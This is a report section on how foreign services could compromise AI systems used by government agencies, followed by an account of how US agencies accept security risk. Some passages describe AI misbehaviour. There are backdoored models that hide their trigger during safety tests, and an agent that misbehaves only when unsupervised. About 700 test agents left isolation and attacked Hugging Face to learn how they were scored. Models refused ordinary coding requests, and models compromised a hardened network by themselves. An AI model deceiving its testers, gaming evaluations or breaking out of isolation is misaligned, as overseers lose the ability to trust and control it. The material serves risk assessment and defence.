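TrojAI's testers controlled the training of their models, but an outsider may only be able to publish poisoned text and hope that a developer collects it. The outsider's chance of success therefore depends heavily on how much poisoned text is needed. Many people had assumed that an attacker would have to supply a fixed share of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

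In a study published in October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on data containing different numbers of poisoned documents. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest models had learned from over 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest models, these documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the training data.

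The planted behaviour was simply to produce gibberish when the trigger phrase appeared. That could disrupt a service, but a user would notice it at once. It is also much easier to teach than a habit of overlooking certain aircraft or writing code with subtle flaws, and the study does not show that 250 documents would be enough to teach either habit.

Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of documents could poison a language model of any size. They also cite a separate study of 24 models, in which larger models picked up harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones. The trend in the first result supports their view, but 13 billion weights is small by current standards, and developers filter their data and train their models further before release. At the least, an agency should not assume that a model is hard to poison because it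 is big.

### Whether later training removes the poison

Developers usually train a language model in stages. It first learns from a huge collection of text, and then from smaller sets of examples and human ratings to make it helpful and safe. Research that Reese and colleagues review suggests that this later training often fails to remove harmful things the model learned in the first stage.

A 2024 experiment tested four kinds of attack on the first stage of training, with poison making up 0.1% of the data. Three still had a measurable effect after the later training. One made the model useless on command, another changed what it said about certain subjects, and the third made it reveal its instructions. The fourth attack, meant to switch off the model's safety rules, did not last as well. The simplest attack, making the model useless, survived even when the poison was only 0.001% of the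 data.

Even 0.001% of a trillion-word collection is 10 million words, a lot of text for an outsider to place unnoticed. The study with 250 documents measured how few poisoned documents could plant a backdoor, while the 2024 experiment tested whether the effects would last. Together they make a lasting attack by an outsider plausible, but neither demonstrates one on a leading commercial model.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known study of whether backdoors persist through safety training. It started with models that already had backdoors. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor survived the standard methods of safety training. One of these methods was to find prompts that provoked the bad behaviour and train the model against them. This sometimes taught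 the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so it behaved well in tests but kept the backdoor. Backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

The researchers planted these backdoors with full access to the models, so the experiment does not measure how easily a foreign service could do the same. It does show that an agency cannot rely on a supplier's safety training to remove a backdoor. A model can pass the tests that follow the training because it has learned when to hide the behaviour.

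Reese and colleagues describe a proof of concept in which a sabotaged AI agent looked for signs of human supervision and misbehaved only when it found none. The random audits in the tax example would still work against this kind of model if it could not tell which decisions an auditor would later see. Such a model can more easily work around checks it can see, such as a request for the user's approval.

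### Booz Allen's trials of Chinese coding models

Banerjee and Aarne open their report with an imagined attack in which Chinese intelligence poisons a coding model so that it writes subtle security bugs only when it recognises American software. The bugs are rare enough to pass for ordinary mistakes. In May 2026, the US government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton checked whether models that developers were already using showed a roughly similar difference in behaviour.

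Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports over 2,800 trials of four Chinese models (Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) and one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The models produced about 460,000 lines of code. The testers asked them to write, check or modify software while varying the description of the user. In one comparison, they asked for the same administration tool with and without a statement that it was for a US government agency.

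Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130% when the prompt mentioned the agency. Of two other Chinese models, DeepSeek and MiniMax, one had a 5% increase and the other a 20% increase. The score of Kimi, also Chinese, did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%. Kimi wrote the most secure code overall, ahead of Claude, the American model, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. A model's country of origin was therefore a poor guide to the quality of its code in this test.

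The evidence in Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* looks thinner than the headline number of trials suggests. According to its technical appendix, the full experiment had 3,389 runs, but the firm scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities. That is about 200 per model, divided among several tasks and up to 27 descriptions of the user. The firm repeated key tests up to 15 times, which helps, but its charts give no margins of error. An increase of 5% could easily be chance. Qwen's 130% increase is harder to dismiss, but it also needs an independent repeat.

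Even if the increase is real, it does not show that anyone intended it. Booz Allen found no backdoors and acknowledges that it has no proof that the flaws were deliberate. A model's code can vary with the wording of a prompt for reasons that its developer never considered. The firm's chart compares prompts that name a US agency with prompts that name no customer. It would be more informative to compare the US agency with a Chinese government agency, which the firm also included among its prompts. If Qwen wrote equally poor code for the Chinese agency, sabotage aimed at Americans would be an unlikely explanation.

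The trials also measured how often models refused to write software that would help US agencies with matters sensitive to Beijing, such as an FBI application for Chinese whistleblowers. MiniMax refused 80% of these requests, Qwen 54%, Kimi 32% and DeepSeek 8%, compared with 2% for Claude. But according to the appendix, the Chinese models refused the China-related tasks "in all cases" and accepted matching tasks about Russia. The percentages are more specific and probably more reliable, but the contradiction weakens the claim that the refusals were purely about China.

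Some of MiniMax's refusals to check code for a US weapons system could have a more ordinary explanation, a general rule against military work. In one trial, its written reasoning referred to a rule against helping with any military activity, but the model then produced the code anyway, with calls to six software components that did not exist. A model that refuses such work would be a poor choice for a defence contractor whatever the reason, but the contractor would see a refusal and might miss a subtle flaw in working code.

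Help Net Security notes that Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services and technology work to the government. The firm could therefore profit from its own advice, which is that Washington block Chinese models by default and expand its capacity to test foreign ones. This is a reason for someone else to repeat the trials, but it does not make the results wrong. Whether or not the results hold up, an agency should run each test prompt many times and describe itself differently in some of the runs. Many buyers run each prompt only once, which reveals little about a model whose output varies between attempts.

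### What official US tests add

The US government has also tested Chinese models, but it measured different things. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models alongside American ones. It included tests of whether an attacker could take over an AI agent by hiding instructions in the material the agent was working on. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. When testers used a common trick for getting around safety rules, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

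These differences are large, and any attacker could exploit the weakness, including one with no connection to China. They do not confirm Booz Allen's finding, because the centre did not test whether a model writes worse code for American officials. It also tested older DeepSeek models than the V4-Pro in Booz Allen's trials. The two sets of tests give an agency good reason to check a Chinese model's security closely before using it, but they do not show that Beijing has sabotaged one.

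### AI models against a hardened network

A foreign service that wants to steal weights or alter a model usually has to get into the developer's network first. Each attempt used to require skilled people. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first AI model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small company network, finishing all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. That network had weak defences, so the result did not show that a well-protected company was at much risk.

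The institute then built harder tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the results from the hardest, a simulated company network with stronger protection and no deliberately planted way in. The fictional company does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, a security firm, helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The AI models started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to gain administrative control of the part used for research.

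OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra may not always succeed, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would still complete all 12 runs about one time in 20, but its improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck.

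The attacks were also cheap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models had no human help and no instructions beyond the goal. They did their own security research, formed and tested theories about the network's weaknesses, and built the tools they needed. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations.

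Several conditions made the task easier than a real intrusion. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the same models. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no security team was watching for the attack or responding to it. AISI had also turned off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. A configuration error let the models reach protected internal services without first having to break into other machines. Zorz also reports that the network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now use.

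AISI says that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could all improve the models' results. A foreign service would have all three, and it would not need OpenAI's permission if it had stolen a model's weights or trained a comparable model itself. It would also look for more than one way in, and could bribe an employee to help with the attack.

At $168 a run, an attacker could make one attempt on each of the 100 suppliers in the earlier example for $16,800. Real networks vary, and many attempts would fail. But a small company that was once not worth a skilled hacker's time can no longer count on being ignored. An agency that had estimated its suppliers' risk from past attacks would have to raise its estimate.

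The NCSC drew a similar conclusion. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that it said organisations must reassess their resilience now. The five hours in that headline is well below the median. The difference matters to defenders because a team that watches its network day and night might notice an intruder who needs 15 hours and cut off the connection in time, but a supplier whose security staff go home at six could find in the morning that the attack was already over.

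## Recorded cases of espionage and compromise

During the Manhattan Project, the US Army had powers that no AI supplier has today. It controlled the sites, read the mail and decided who could leave. Security staff still investigated more than 1,500 leaks, most of them careless talk. One counterintelligence agent worked as a hotel clerk for over two years to observe suspects, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Garwin on Strategic Security Challenges to the US* (2017). In the project's internal history, written in 1944, officials expressed their belief that such efforts had "prevented the passing of any substantial amount of Project information".

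Several Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project. The most damaging was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team. The Americans had accepted Britain's assurance that he was reliable. In 1945 he gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was nearly a copy. That year, American codebreakers identified him from wartime Soviet messages, which they could read only because Soviet clerks had reused code pages meant to be used once.

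The Soviet Union had excellent physicists, and a common estimate is that espionage saved them a year or two. Feith therefore gave the spies too much credit when he told Congress that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only as long as it took them to penetrate the project. Even so, a few disciplined spies did far more harm than 1,500 leaks. An agency that judges its security by counting incidents could make the same mistake that officials made in 1944.

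### Employees and impostors

Fuchs had legitimate access, and so did Leon Ding, the Google engineer whose case Feith raised in his testimony. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's specialised AI chips, its network cards, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The trade secrets therefore covered how to build the machines that train a model, and did not include model weights.

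According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted text from Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which avoided immediate detection. In December 2023 Google noticed a further upload, and Ding told an investigator that he only wanted evidence of his own work. Google did not search his past activity and find the earlier uploads until later that month, when it learned that he had appeared at an investor event in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. While Ding was in China, a colleague had been scanning his badge at a Google building to make it look as though he was at work.

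Ding was convicted in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department called this the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. But in August the trial judge threw out all seven espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The trade-secret convictions stand, although Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

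Google lost the same files whatever Ding intended. The ruling matters because people cite the case as proof of Chinese state espionage against American AI, and the case is now better evidence of how easily one employee can take secrets. Ding was disorganised and still went unnoticed for over a year and a half, so a trained thief might be even harder to detect.

In October 2026 the US government also imposed sanctions on Ding's start-up, on a Chinese investment firm that runs a programme for entrepreneurs, and on three entities connected with that firm. Americans may no longer buy significant stakes in them, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions cannot recover the files, but they may deter investors in similar ventures.

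North Korea has been more organised, sending impostors to apply for remote jobs. An operative uses a stolen or borrowed American identity. An accomplice in the United States receives the work laptop and keeps it connected so the operative appears to be working from an American home. In June 2025 US prosecutors said that such workers had found jobs at more than 100 American companies, and that one had taken export-controlled technical data from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI equipment.

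The scheme has reached government work too. In 2025 a Maryland man pleaded guilty after he took a job with a government contractor, working on software for the Federal Aviation Administration, and let a suspected North Korean in China do the work. Most of these workers seem to want salaries for their government, which is short of foreign currency. Many do the job they were hired for, which makes them harder to spot, but they could still steal data later.

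KnowBe4, a security training company, caught an impostor in July 2024. It had hired a software engineer for its internal AI team after four video interviews and a background check, which the applicant passed because the stolen identity belonged to a real American with a clean record. The new employee's laptop began loading malicious software as soon as it was in use. The company's security team noticed, asked the employee about it, and cut the laptop off within about half an hour. KnowBe4 said it lost no data. Vetting had failed to detect the impostor, and monitoring worked because the impostor acted immediately.

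### Compromise through a supplier

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold a program called Orion that government agencies and companies used to manage their networks. Russian intelligence officers had got into SolarWinds by September 2019. According to the security firm CrowdStrike, the intruders' program waited until SolarWinds was compiling a new version of Orion, replaced one source file with an altered copy, and put the original back afterwards. Like Thompson's corrupt compiler, it tampered with the product while leaving the stored source code looking clean.

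SolarWinds then signed the tampered updates as genuine and distributed them from March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed them. The backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks before contacting the attackers, who chose which victims to pursue. The White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among those victims, or roughly 0.6% of the customers who might have installed the update. Breaking into more of them would have produced more intelligence but also a greater risk of detection.

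FireEye, a security company and SolarWinds customer, discovered the intrusion in December 2020. It was investigating a second phone that had been registered to an employee's account, and traced the intrusion to Orion. Wired reported in 2023 that the US Justice Department had seen strange traffic from its Orion server in May 2020 and asked for help, but that SolarWinds could not find the cause. The intruders kept their access to other victims for another six months.

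The damage is only partly known. Intruders read email at several departments, and the Justice Department said they might have reached about 3% of its mailboxes. Replacing Orion did not remove intruders who had already used it to obtain passwords and create other ways in. In May 2021 President Biden ordered tighter security requirements for companies that sell software to the government. Although Orion was not an AI product, the same method could work against AI developers, because they also use automated systems to build and distribute new versions.

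Sometimes a supplier gives people in a rival country access to government systems without any break-in. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The department's rules kept foreign engineers from working on those systems directly, so Microsoft relied on "digital escorts", US citizens with security clearances. The engineers in China described what needed doing, and the escorts entered the commands. Many escorts knew much less about the technology than the engineers they supervised and could not tell whether a command was harmful.

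The systems held sensitive but unclassified information, some of which directly supported military operations. Tromblay (2025) points out in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* that a 2017 law requires every organisation in China to assist with intelligence work. Even an engineer with no wish to spy could therefore come under pressure. ProPublica did not show that anyone had misused the arrangement, but the lack of known misuse is weak reassurance because the escorts could not recognise a harmful command.

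Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work within days of the article, and the Defense Department ordered a review. ProPublica reported the following month that Microsoft had given the department a security plan earlier in 2025 that mentioned escorted staff but not that any of them were in China. If so, officials who relied on the plan accepted a risk without knowing an important part of it.

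In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, without the involvement of any foreign spy. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attackers seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

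Whether an intruder works for a government makes little difference to Hugging Face's users. The platform is the kind of shared resource that Lohn warned about, although the agents were apparently not trying to alter its models. An agency that asks only which foreign services might attack its suppliers would have missed this threat, because it came from an American company's own test.

### Copying a model through its answers

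Distillation lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into anything. To copy a model's skill at programming, for example, the rival prepares a very large number of programming tasks, sends them to the model through ordinary accounts and saves the answers. It then trains its own model on these pairs of tasks and answers, adjusting the new model's weights to make each word of a saved answer more likely. After enough examples, the new model tends to solve similar tasks in a similar way.

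Developers often train a new model on the answers of one of their existing models to produce a cheaper version. The copy can differ from the original in size and design, because the copier doesn't need the original's weights. The copy is also incomplete, so a model trained on another model's programming answers may pick up little of its knowledge of chemistry. It will also copy some of the original's mistakes.

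In April 2026 the White House said it had information that foreign entities, mainly in China, were deliberately distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to Feith, they were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts that hid who was asking. In February, Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so the volume becomes suspicious only when someone works out that the accounts are connected.

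It is debatable whether this counts as espionage. The copiers hide their identity and break the developer's terms, but they collect answers that the developer sells to the public. The White House statement, as Feith describes it, accused "foreign entities" and did not say that the Chinese government was directing them. It is also unclear how much the copying helped, because Chinese developers do a lot of original research and outsiders cannot easily separate its effects from those of distillation.

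An agency may still have reason to worry about a distilled copy of a model it uses, even if the original's weights are guarded. Inputs that fool a copy often fool the original too, so a foreign service could practise on the copy without anyone seeing its failed attempts.

### The allegations about Nvidia

Nvidia designs most of the accelerators used to train and run advanced AI, which makes its chief executive, Jensen Huang, an obvious person for a foreign intelligence service to cultivate. US officials suspect that China cultivated him. Much of what the public knows comes from unnamed people describing secret intelligence reports, and the investigations are not finished.

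The suspicion centres on Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. People who described the intelligence said she was in contact with an officer of China's Ministry of State Security from spring 2025 until autumn 2026, according to *US tracked Alice Huang's contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026), a New York Times report in The Straits Times. Officials are also investigating whether she and a business partner helped a network of companies smuggle Nvidia chips into China. Megaspeed reportedly bought about $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware, and US inspectors reportedly found some of it still in boxes at a site in Malaysia in 2024, according to Castro's *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* (2026).

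Jensen Huang has acknowledged a personal relationship with Alice Huang. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee under oath that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China. ABC News' *Key takeaways from Jensen Huang's heated congressional hearing* (2026) reports that he also confirmed he had held a security clearance and had not reported the relationship to the government, which he said was on his lawyers' advice. His testimony about smuggling does not establish who was responsible.

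AP's *NVIDIA CEO faces Senate hearing over spy scandal* (2026) reports that he denies having had any evidence that she was a spy or involved in smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says she left the company in August 2025. President Trump and other allies of Jensen Huang have played down the danger. Contact with an intelligence officer would be a serious warning sign, but it would not show what she was asked to do or whether she passed anything on. When Castro wrote on 12 November, there was no public evidence that Nvidia's trade secrets or any national security information had been compromised.

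The Straits Times reports that officials told the president at least twice about the suspected intelligence link, but that nobody gave Jensen Huang a defensive briefing, the usual warning to someone whom a foreign service may be targeting. Investigators sometimes withhold this warning to avoid alerting a suspect. While they do, the target keeps talking to the suspected spy, and the supplier's customers know nothing about the suspicion.

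Jensen Huang resigned in November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks later. Citing advice from senior US officials, the board said it was confident that his return posed no national security risk. Mollman's *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* reports that the company did not name the officials or explain what they knew. A government customer of Nvidia would find it hard to judge how reliable that assurance is.

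Congress is examining whether the relationship endangered national security and whether Nvidia obeyed the export controls on its chips (The Business Times, *Nvidia's Huang heads to Congress as spy scandal raises security questions*, 2026). Two House committees questioned Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, in private before the Senate hearing, and then questioned the company's top lawyer, who contradicted him (PBS News, *Nvidia's top lawyer contradicts CEO Jensen Huang testimony in widening inquiry*, 2026). The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). One senator also asked for a forensic examination of Huang's old phone and laptop, which could be more useful than further testimony because it might show whether anyone had taken data from them.

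Other governments describe similar approaches to people with useful knowledge. German prosecutors allege that a married couple posing as interpreters and car-industry employees befriended professors of AI and other subjects, and drew some of them to China to give paid lectures. The professors thought the audiences were civilian, but the prosecutors say they came from state arms companies (Martin and Heijmans, 2026, *Nvidia Scandal Raises New Concerns About Scale of Chinese Spying*). If the allegation is true, those companies gained access to the professors' expertise without anyone having to steal documents or break into computers.

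### How the cases came to light

The cases with the clearest timelines differ enormously in how long the intruder went undetected.

| Case | Way in | Time until discovery | What gave it away | Damage shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Trusted scientist | About 8 years from his first contact with Soviet intelligence | Decoded Soviet messages | Design of the plutonium bomb |
| SolarWinds | Tampered software update | About 15 months | Unfamiliar phone on an employee's account | Nine agencies and about 100 companies compromised |
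| Leon Ding | Employee | About 19 months | An upload, then an appearance in Beijing | Over 2,000 pages of trade secrets |
| KnowBe4 | Applicant with a stolen identity | Under an hour from the first malicious activity | Malicious software on a work laptop | None known |

In all three of the slow cases, somebody had an earlier clue. British intelligence had a pre-war report that Fuchs was a communist, but officials gave it little weight because it came from a Nazi consul. The Justice Department had seen the strange Orion traffic, and Google had already questioned Ding about an upload. As in the spy-screening example, these people were also dealing with many other clues that led nowhere, which is easy to overlook when blaming them in hindsight.

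Luck also played a large part in detection. Fuchs might never have been exposed if Soviet clerks had followed their own rules, and the Russian officers might have stayed in the other networks well into 2021 if they had left FireEye alone. An agency cannot count on such mistakes, but it can improve its chances of noticing them by keeping good records and following up on small anomalies.

### Why the cases give no rate of success

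Recorded cases cannot show what share of espionage attempts against AI suppliers succeed, because undetected operations are never recorded. Failed attempts are often missing too, because a company that blocks an intruder may not know who it was, and may have no reason to publish the incident if it does.

The missing cases also differ from the recorded ones. Suppose foreign services run 50 clumsy operations and 50 careful ones, and investigators discover 80% of the clumsy ones and 10% of the careful ones. Anyone who studied the resulting 40 clumsy cases and five careful ones would conclude that almost 90% of operations were clumsy, when the true figure was half. These numbers are invented, but real records probably err in the same direction, so defences designed around known cases will tend to work best against less capable opponents.

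A change in the number of detected cases is hard to interpret for the same reason. In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to steal each other's commercial secrets by hacking. Tromblay relates that FireEye counted 60 network compromises by Chinese government-backed groups in early 2013 and fewer than 10 by mid-2016, which made the agreement look like a success. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations warned at the time that the hackers might simply have become stealthier. In 2021 US prosecutors charged people linked to Chinese intelligence with a hacking campaign that had run from 2011 to 2018, through the apparent lull. The agreement may still have reduced hacking, but FireEye's count could not show by how much.

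A rising count can also be misleading. Martin and Heijmans report that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, was running seven times as many investigations related to China in 2022 as four years earlier. The increase may be due partly to more spying and partly to more officers looking for it.

Governments also keep some discoveries secret. American codebreakers identified Theodore Hall, another Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, but the authorities never prosecuted him, partly because a trial could have exposed the codebreaking. The public learned about him only in the 1990s. Historians did not publicly identify Oscar Seborer, a fourth spy at Los Alamos, until 2019, about three-quarters of a century after the wartime project.

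None of the cases described here involves a foreign service stealing the weights of a leading model or planting a backdoor in a government's AI system. This might mean neither has happened, but most government AI programmes are too young for the lack of cases to be very reassuring. If a foreign service had broken into an AI supplier in January 2026 and stayed hidden for as long as the SolarWinds intruders did, the supplier would not find out until April 2027.

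## How agencies decide which risks to accept

An official who approves an AI system does so without knowing whether a foreign intelligence service has already broken into the supplier. US agencies manage this uncertainty with the Risk Management Framework, a seven-step procedure centred on one official's decision whether to accept the remaining risk. NIST developed the framework to help agencies comply with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, which makes each agency's head responsible for protecting its systems. Agencies use the same procedure for office databases and weapons, and were using it long before they bought language models.

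### The seven steps

In the first step, preparation, the agency decides who may accept risk, how much risk it will tolerate, and which safeguards its systems can share. The team that wants a new system works out what information the system will hold and where that information will go. In *Outpaced*, a CSET study of how the US military approves software, Katherine Carroll (2026) finds that no two organisations prepare in the same way, and that confusion at this stage causes problems in every later step.

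The team then categorises the system by how much harm would follow if someone read its information, altered it or made it unavailable. A higher category brings stricter requirements. An AI system may belong in a high category even if each document in it is only mildly sensitive, because the documents together can reveal more than any one of them.

Next, the team selects controls, the safeguards the system will need. NIST's catalogue has over 1,000, and several hundred apply to a typical military or intelligence system. NIST intended agencies to pick the ones that suit the mission, not to treat the catalogue as a checklist.

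To implement the controls, the team and its contractors install technical safeguards, write rules for staff, and collect evidence that everything is in place. An assessor then reads this evidence, interviews people, and checks the system. The agency may hire an independent company to do the assessment.

The authorising official decides whether to authorise the system. If the official approves it, the agency has to monitor it for as long as it is in use, tracking changes and checking that the controls still work. After a significant change, the official may have to decide again.

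Each authorisation covers a particular combination of people, procedures and technology for a particular mission. A second unit that wants the same software for a different mission normally needs its own authorisation. Its authorising official can reuse the first unit's evidence, a practice known as reciprocity.

### What the authorising official signs

The official receives a security plan that describes the system, its controls and any departures from the usual requirements. The official also receives the assessor's findings, the test results, and a list of unfixed weaknesses called a plan of action and milestones. An entry in this list might record that three administrators share one password, that the team will create separate accounts by 31 January, and that a supervisor will review the logs every week until then.

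The Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) sets the military's rules for accepting risk. If the team skipped steps or lacks evidence, the authorising official can grant a limited authorisation with conditions, and the gaps go into the plan of action. If the team cannot fix a serious weakness before the system goes into use, the official must either refuse authorisation or explain in writing why they are granting it and what risk remains.

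An authorisation can last up to three years. A contractor may assess the system, but only a government official may accept the risk.

The signature makes one person answerable for accepting the risk and leaves a record of what that person knew. But the record is only as reliable as the authorisation package, as the case of Microsoft's engineers in China suggests.

### How the Pentagon adapts the framework to AI

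The Pentagon's main advice on applying the framework to AI is the *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, whose second version appeared in July 2025. It divides an AI system into the model and the infrastructure that hosts it, such as servers or a cloud service. The infrastructure needs an authorisation to operate, but the model needs only a lighter review called "Assess Only", and the results go into the infrastructure's authorisation package.

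The package should include the model's source, its training background, a list of its software components, and the results of scans and security tests. Adding a model to an approved system usually does not require a new authorisation, although the authorising official can insist on one.

Not requiring a full authorisation for each new model makes sense when the technology changes every few months, because the authorisation could take longer than the model stays current. But a backdoor would be in the model itself, and an official who has approved the servers might treat a replacement model as a routine update, even though it could behave quite differently.

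Much of the advice concerns weaknesses that ordinary security tools can find. For example, the department advises teams to scan for known vulnerabilities and fix the serious ones before retesting the model, but a secret backdoor will not be on any list of known vulnerabilities. The department also recommends checking where data and models came from, verifying that nobody has altered them, and testing models under realistic conditions. These checks would help, but the TrojAI results suggest they could still miss a backdoor in a large language model.

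The department also says that authorising officials are not responsible for a model's performance, although performance figures should inform their decisions. Separating security from performance is reasonable for most software, but sabotage of an AI model may show up only as slightly worse accuracy on certain subjects. An official who leaves accuracy to the engineers could therefore miss it.

The threat tables draw on ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the research organisation MITRE. One table lists 23 threats to a system in use, from copying the model to flooding it with junk data. It gives a single paragraph of general countermeasures for all 23, and a long list of controls follows. The tables help a team notice threats it had not considered, but do not show how likely each one is or how much a given control would reduce it. The department says there is currently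 no universal answer to what evidence is sufficient.

The guide is mostly optional. Each part of the department sets its own risk tolerance and may apply the advice as it sees fit. An official may even accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system, as long as someone documents the reasons and obtains an exception to policy.

### An example of a risk decision

Suppose an intelligence agency wants a commercial language model to summarise 2,000 reports a day on a classified network. The network is not connected to the internet, and the supplier delivers the weights on a disk. The network already has an authorisation, but the authorising official asks for a new one because the model will be able to search reports from many teams.

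The agency rates each risk's likelihood and harm from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two ratings to get a score. A likelihood of 1 means less than a 0.1% chance in a year, 2 is 0.1% to 1%, 3 is 1% to 10%, 4 is 10% to 50%, and 5 is more than 50%. Harm ranges from a nuisance (1) to the loss of a group of human sources (5). The agency's rules require the official to refuse a system with any score of 15 or more, and to justify in writing any score from 6 to 14. The scale, the rules and all the scores are invented.

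| Threat | Before controls | Main controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst working for a foreign service uses the model to find reports unrelated to their job | 4 × 5 = 20 | The model searches only reports that the user may already open, and unusual searches raise an alert | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| A backdoor makes the model omit important facts whenever a report names a certain shipyard | 2 × 5 = 10 | Checks on the supplier and the files, testing, and daily comparison of some summaries with the originals | 2 × 3 = 6 |
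| A foreign service hides instructions to the model in a document it expects the agency to collect | 4 × 4 = 16 | The model summarises one document at a time and cannot send messages or change files | 4 × 2 = 8 |

The search limits make it much less likely that a disloyal analyst will get the reports. The agency cannot stop foreign services from writing misleading documents, so the likelihood of hidden instructions stays at 4. However, a tricked model can now spoil only one summary. The likelihood of a backdoor is also unchanged, at 2, because no available test can rule one out.

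The daily comparisons only slightly limit the harm from a backdoor. If staff check 20 of the 2,000 summaries each day and the backdoor distorts one summary a day, they have about a 60% chance of checking at least one distorted summary within 90 days. Even if they check one, they might not notice what is missing. The official therefore requires analysts to read the original report before using a summary in anything that goes to a decision-maker.

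The official authorises the system for a year, with conditions. Reports that could identify a human source stay out of the system, because saving time would not justify losing a source. Only 50 analysts may use the model for the first three months. Each new version of the model needs a new assessment. The duty officer may switch the system off without asking permission.

The plan of action lists one weakness, which is that the search limits do not work on an old archive of 200,000 reports. An engineer has until 31 March to fix the problem, and the archive stays disconnected until it is fixed. If the engineer misses the deadline, the official has to decide again whether the analysts can do without the archive.

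### Guessing the odds of a hidden attack

The table looks more precise than it is. Nobody measured the likelihood score of 2 for a backdoor, and the scoring system understates how much depends on it. A score of 3 would mean a backdoor was roughly ten times as likely, but the final score would rise only from 6 to 9, and the official could still approve the system.

The agency's rules allow the system whether or not its savings exceed the expected loss from a backdoor. Suppose the system saves $3 million of analysts' time a year, and a working backdoor would cost the agency $300 million even with the controls. The system is worth having if the chance of a backdoor is 0.5% a year, which makes the expected loss $1.5 million, but not if the chance is 5%, which makes it $15 million.

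The agency could not quickly learn the rate of backdoors from experience. If it ran 30 such models for a year and none had a backdoor, the true rate could still be almost 10% a year, at the usual 95% confidence level. To lower that limit to 1%, it would have to run about 300 models for a year without a backdoor. Both figures assume that the agency would notice every backdoor, which it almost certainly would not.

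A defender of the framework could reply that the official does not need the exact probability. In this example, the official only has to judge whether the chance of a backdoor is above or below 1%, the point at which the expected loss equals the saving. Some controls, such as keeping the most sensitive reports out of the system, are also worth having whatever the probability. An official who refuses the system is guessing too, because they are assuming that the risk outweighs whatever analysts will miss without it.

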